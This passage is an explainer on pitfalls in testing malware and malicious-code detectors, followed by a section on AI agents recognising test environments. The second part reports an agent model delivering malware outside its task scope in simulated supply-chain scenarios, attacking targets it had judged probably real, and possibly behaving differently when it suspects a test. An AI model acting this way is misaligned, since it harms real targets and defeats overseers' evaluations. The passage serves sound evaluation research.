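They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences, and every one had made at least three of these mistakes. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% were affected by using information that would be unavailable in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of their mistakes. All 49 authors who replied to a survey agreed that their own paper might have made at least one.

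Even a careful test can easily use the wrong base rate. Ryan and colleagues estimated that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, but tested models at a ratio of ten to one to save resources. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have 90% precision at the ratio they tested, but 55% at the ratio they estimated for PyPI.

### Data from the future

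Researchers often split their files at random into training and test data. The detector can then be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2015, which is impossible in real use. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so training on one later example can help the detector recognize many others.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With random splits, the classifiers DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained both classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on later ones, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

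They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- All training files must be older than all test files.
- Harmless and harmful files must come from the same period.
- The share of harmful files in the test must match the share in real use.

Without the second rule, a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the system functions they call. Breaking the rules can also change which detector looks best. Of three classifiers, MaMaDroid had the highest published score, 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. In a test that followed all three rules, it came last, and a neural network came first with 0.64.

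A longer version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps over five years and again found that performance could fall by up to half. The change over time was smaller for Windows programs and PDF files. On npm, one version of SAP fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023. The 2026 npm study attributes this to attackers writing simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages, so a detector can become outdated even when attackers don't invent better ways to disguise code.

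For agents' code, the model version that wrote it may matter more than when it was written. A company could train its detector on code from earlier models and test it on code from a newer one, since the detector will have to work on a new model's code after the next upgrade.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it realises that its environment is artificial. In their analysis of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to be confident in their conclusions. In 89% of runs across their 100 other scenarios, Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model.

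A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the test overstates the danger. If it suspects that the test is measuring its alignment, it may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tried to make the simulation more convincing. They gave the language model that ran it tools for details it tended to get wrong, such as file hashes (strings calculated from a file's contents), and extra turns to correct errors. Astra still found real mistakes, but it also reported some that did not exist. It called one hash synthetic because it counted 63 characters instead of the actual 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described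 as probably real. Its remarks about the simulation may therefore have been excuses for attacking rather than the cause.

Comparisons within a simulation are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. In ten scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malware in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After Souly and colleagues added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). The simulation was otherwise the same, so the line very probably caused the drop. But neither rate is an estimate of how often Astra would attack in real use, because the researchers picked the scenarios in which Astra misbehaved most often and switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking.

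Such a test can show that a model can carry out an attack and that it sometimes ignores the limits of its task, which is a failure even in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, because models have said so wrongly while attacking real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

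When an agent knows it is being tested, this mainly affects the measured detection rate for concealed code. Testers can measure the false positive rate on agents' everyday work. But they have to stage nearly all the harmful examples, and an agent that realizes this may hide code less carefully than it otherwise would, or refuse to hide any. Code from real incidents, such as the July pull request, avoids this problem, but there is too little of it to estimate a detection rate.
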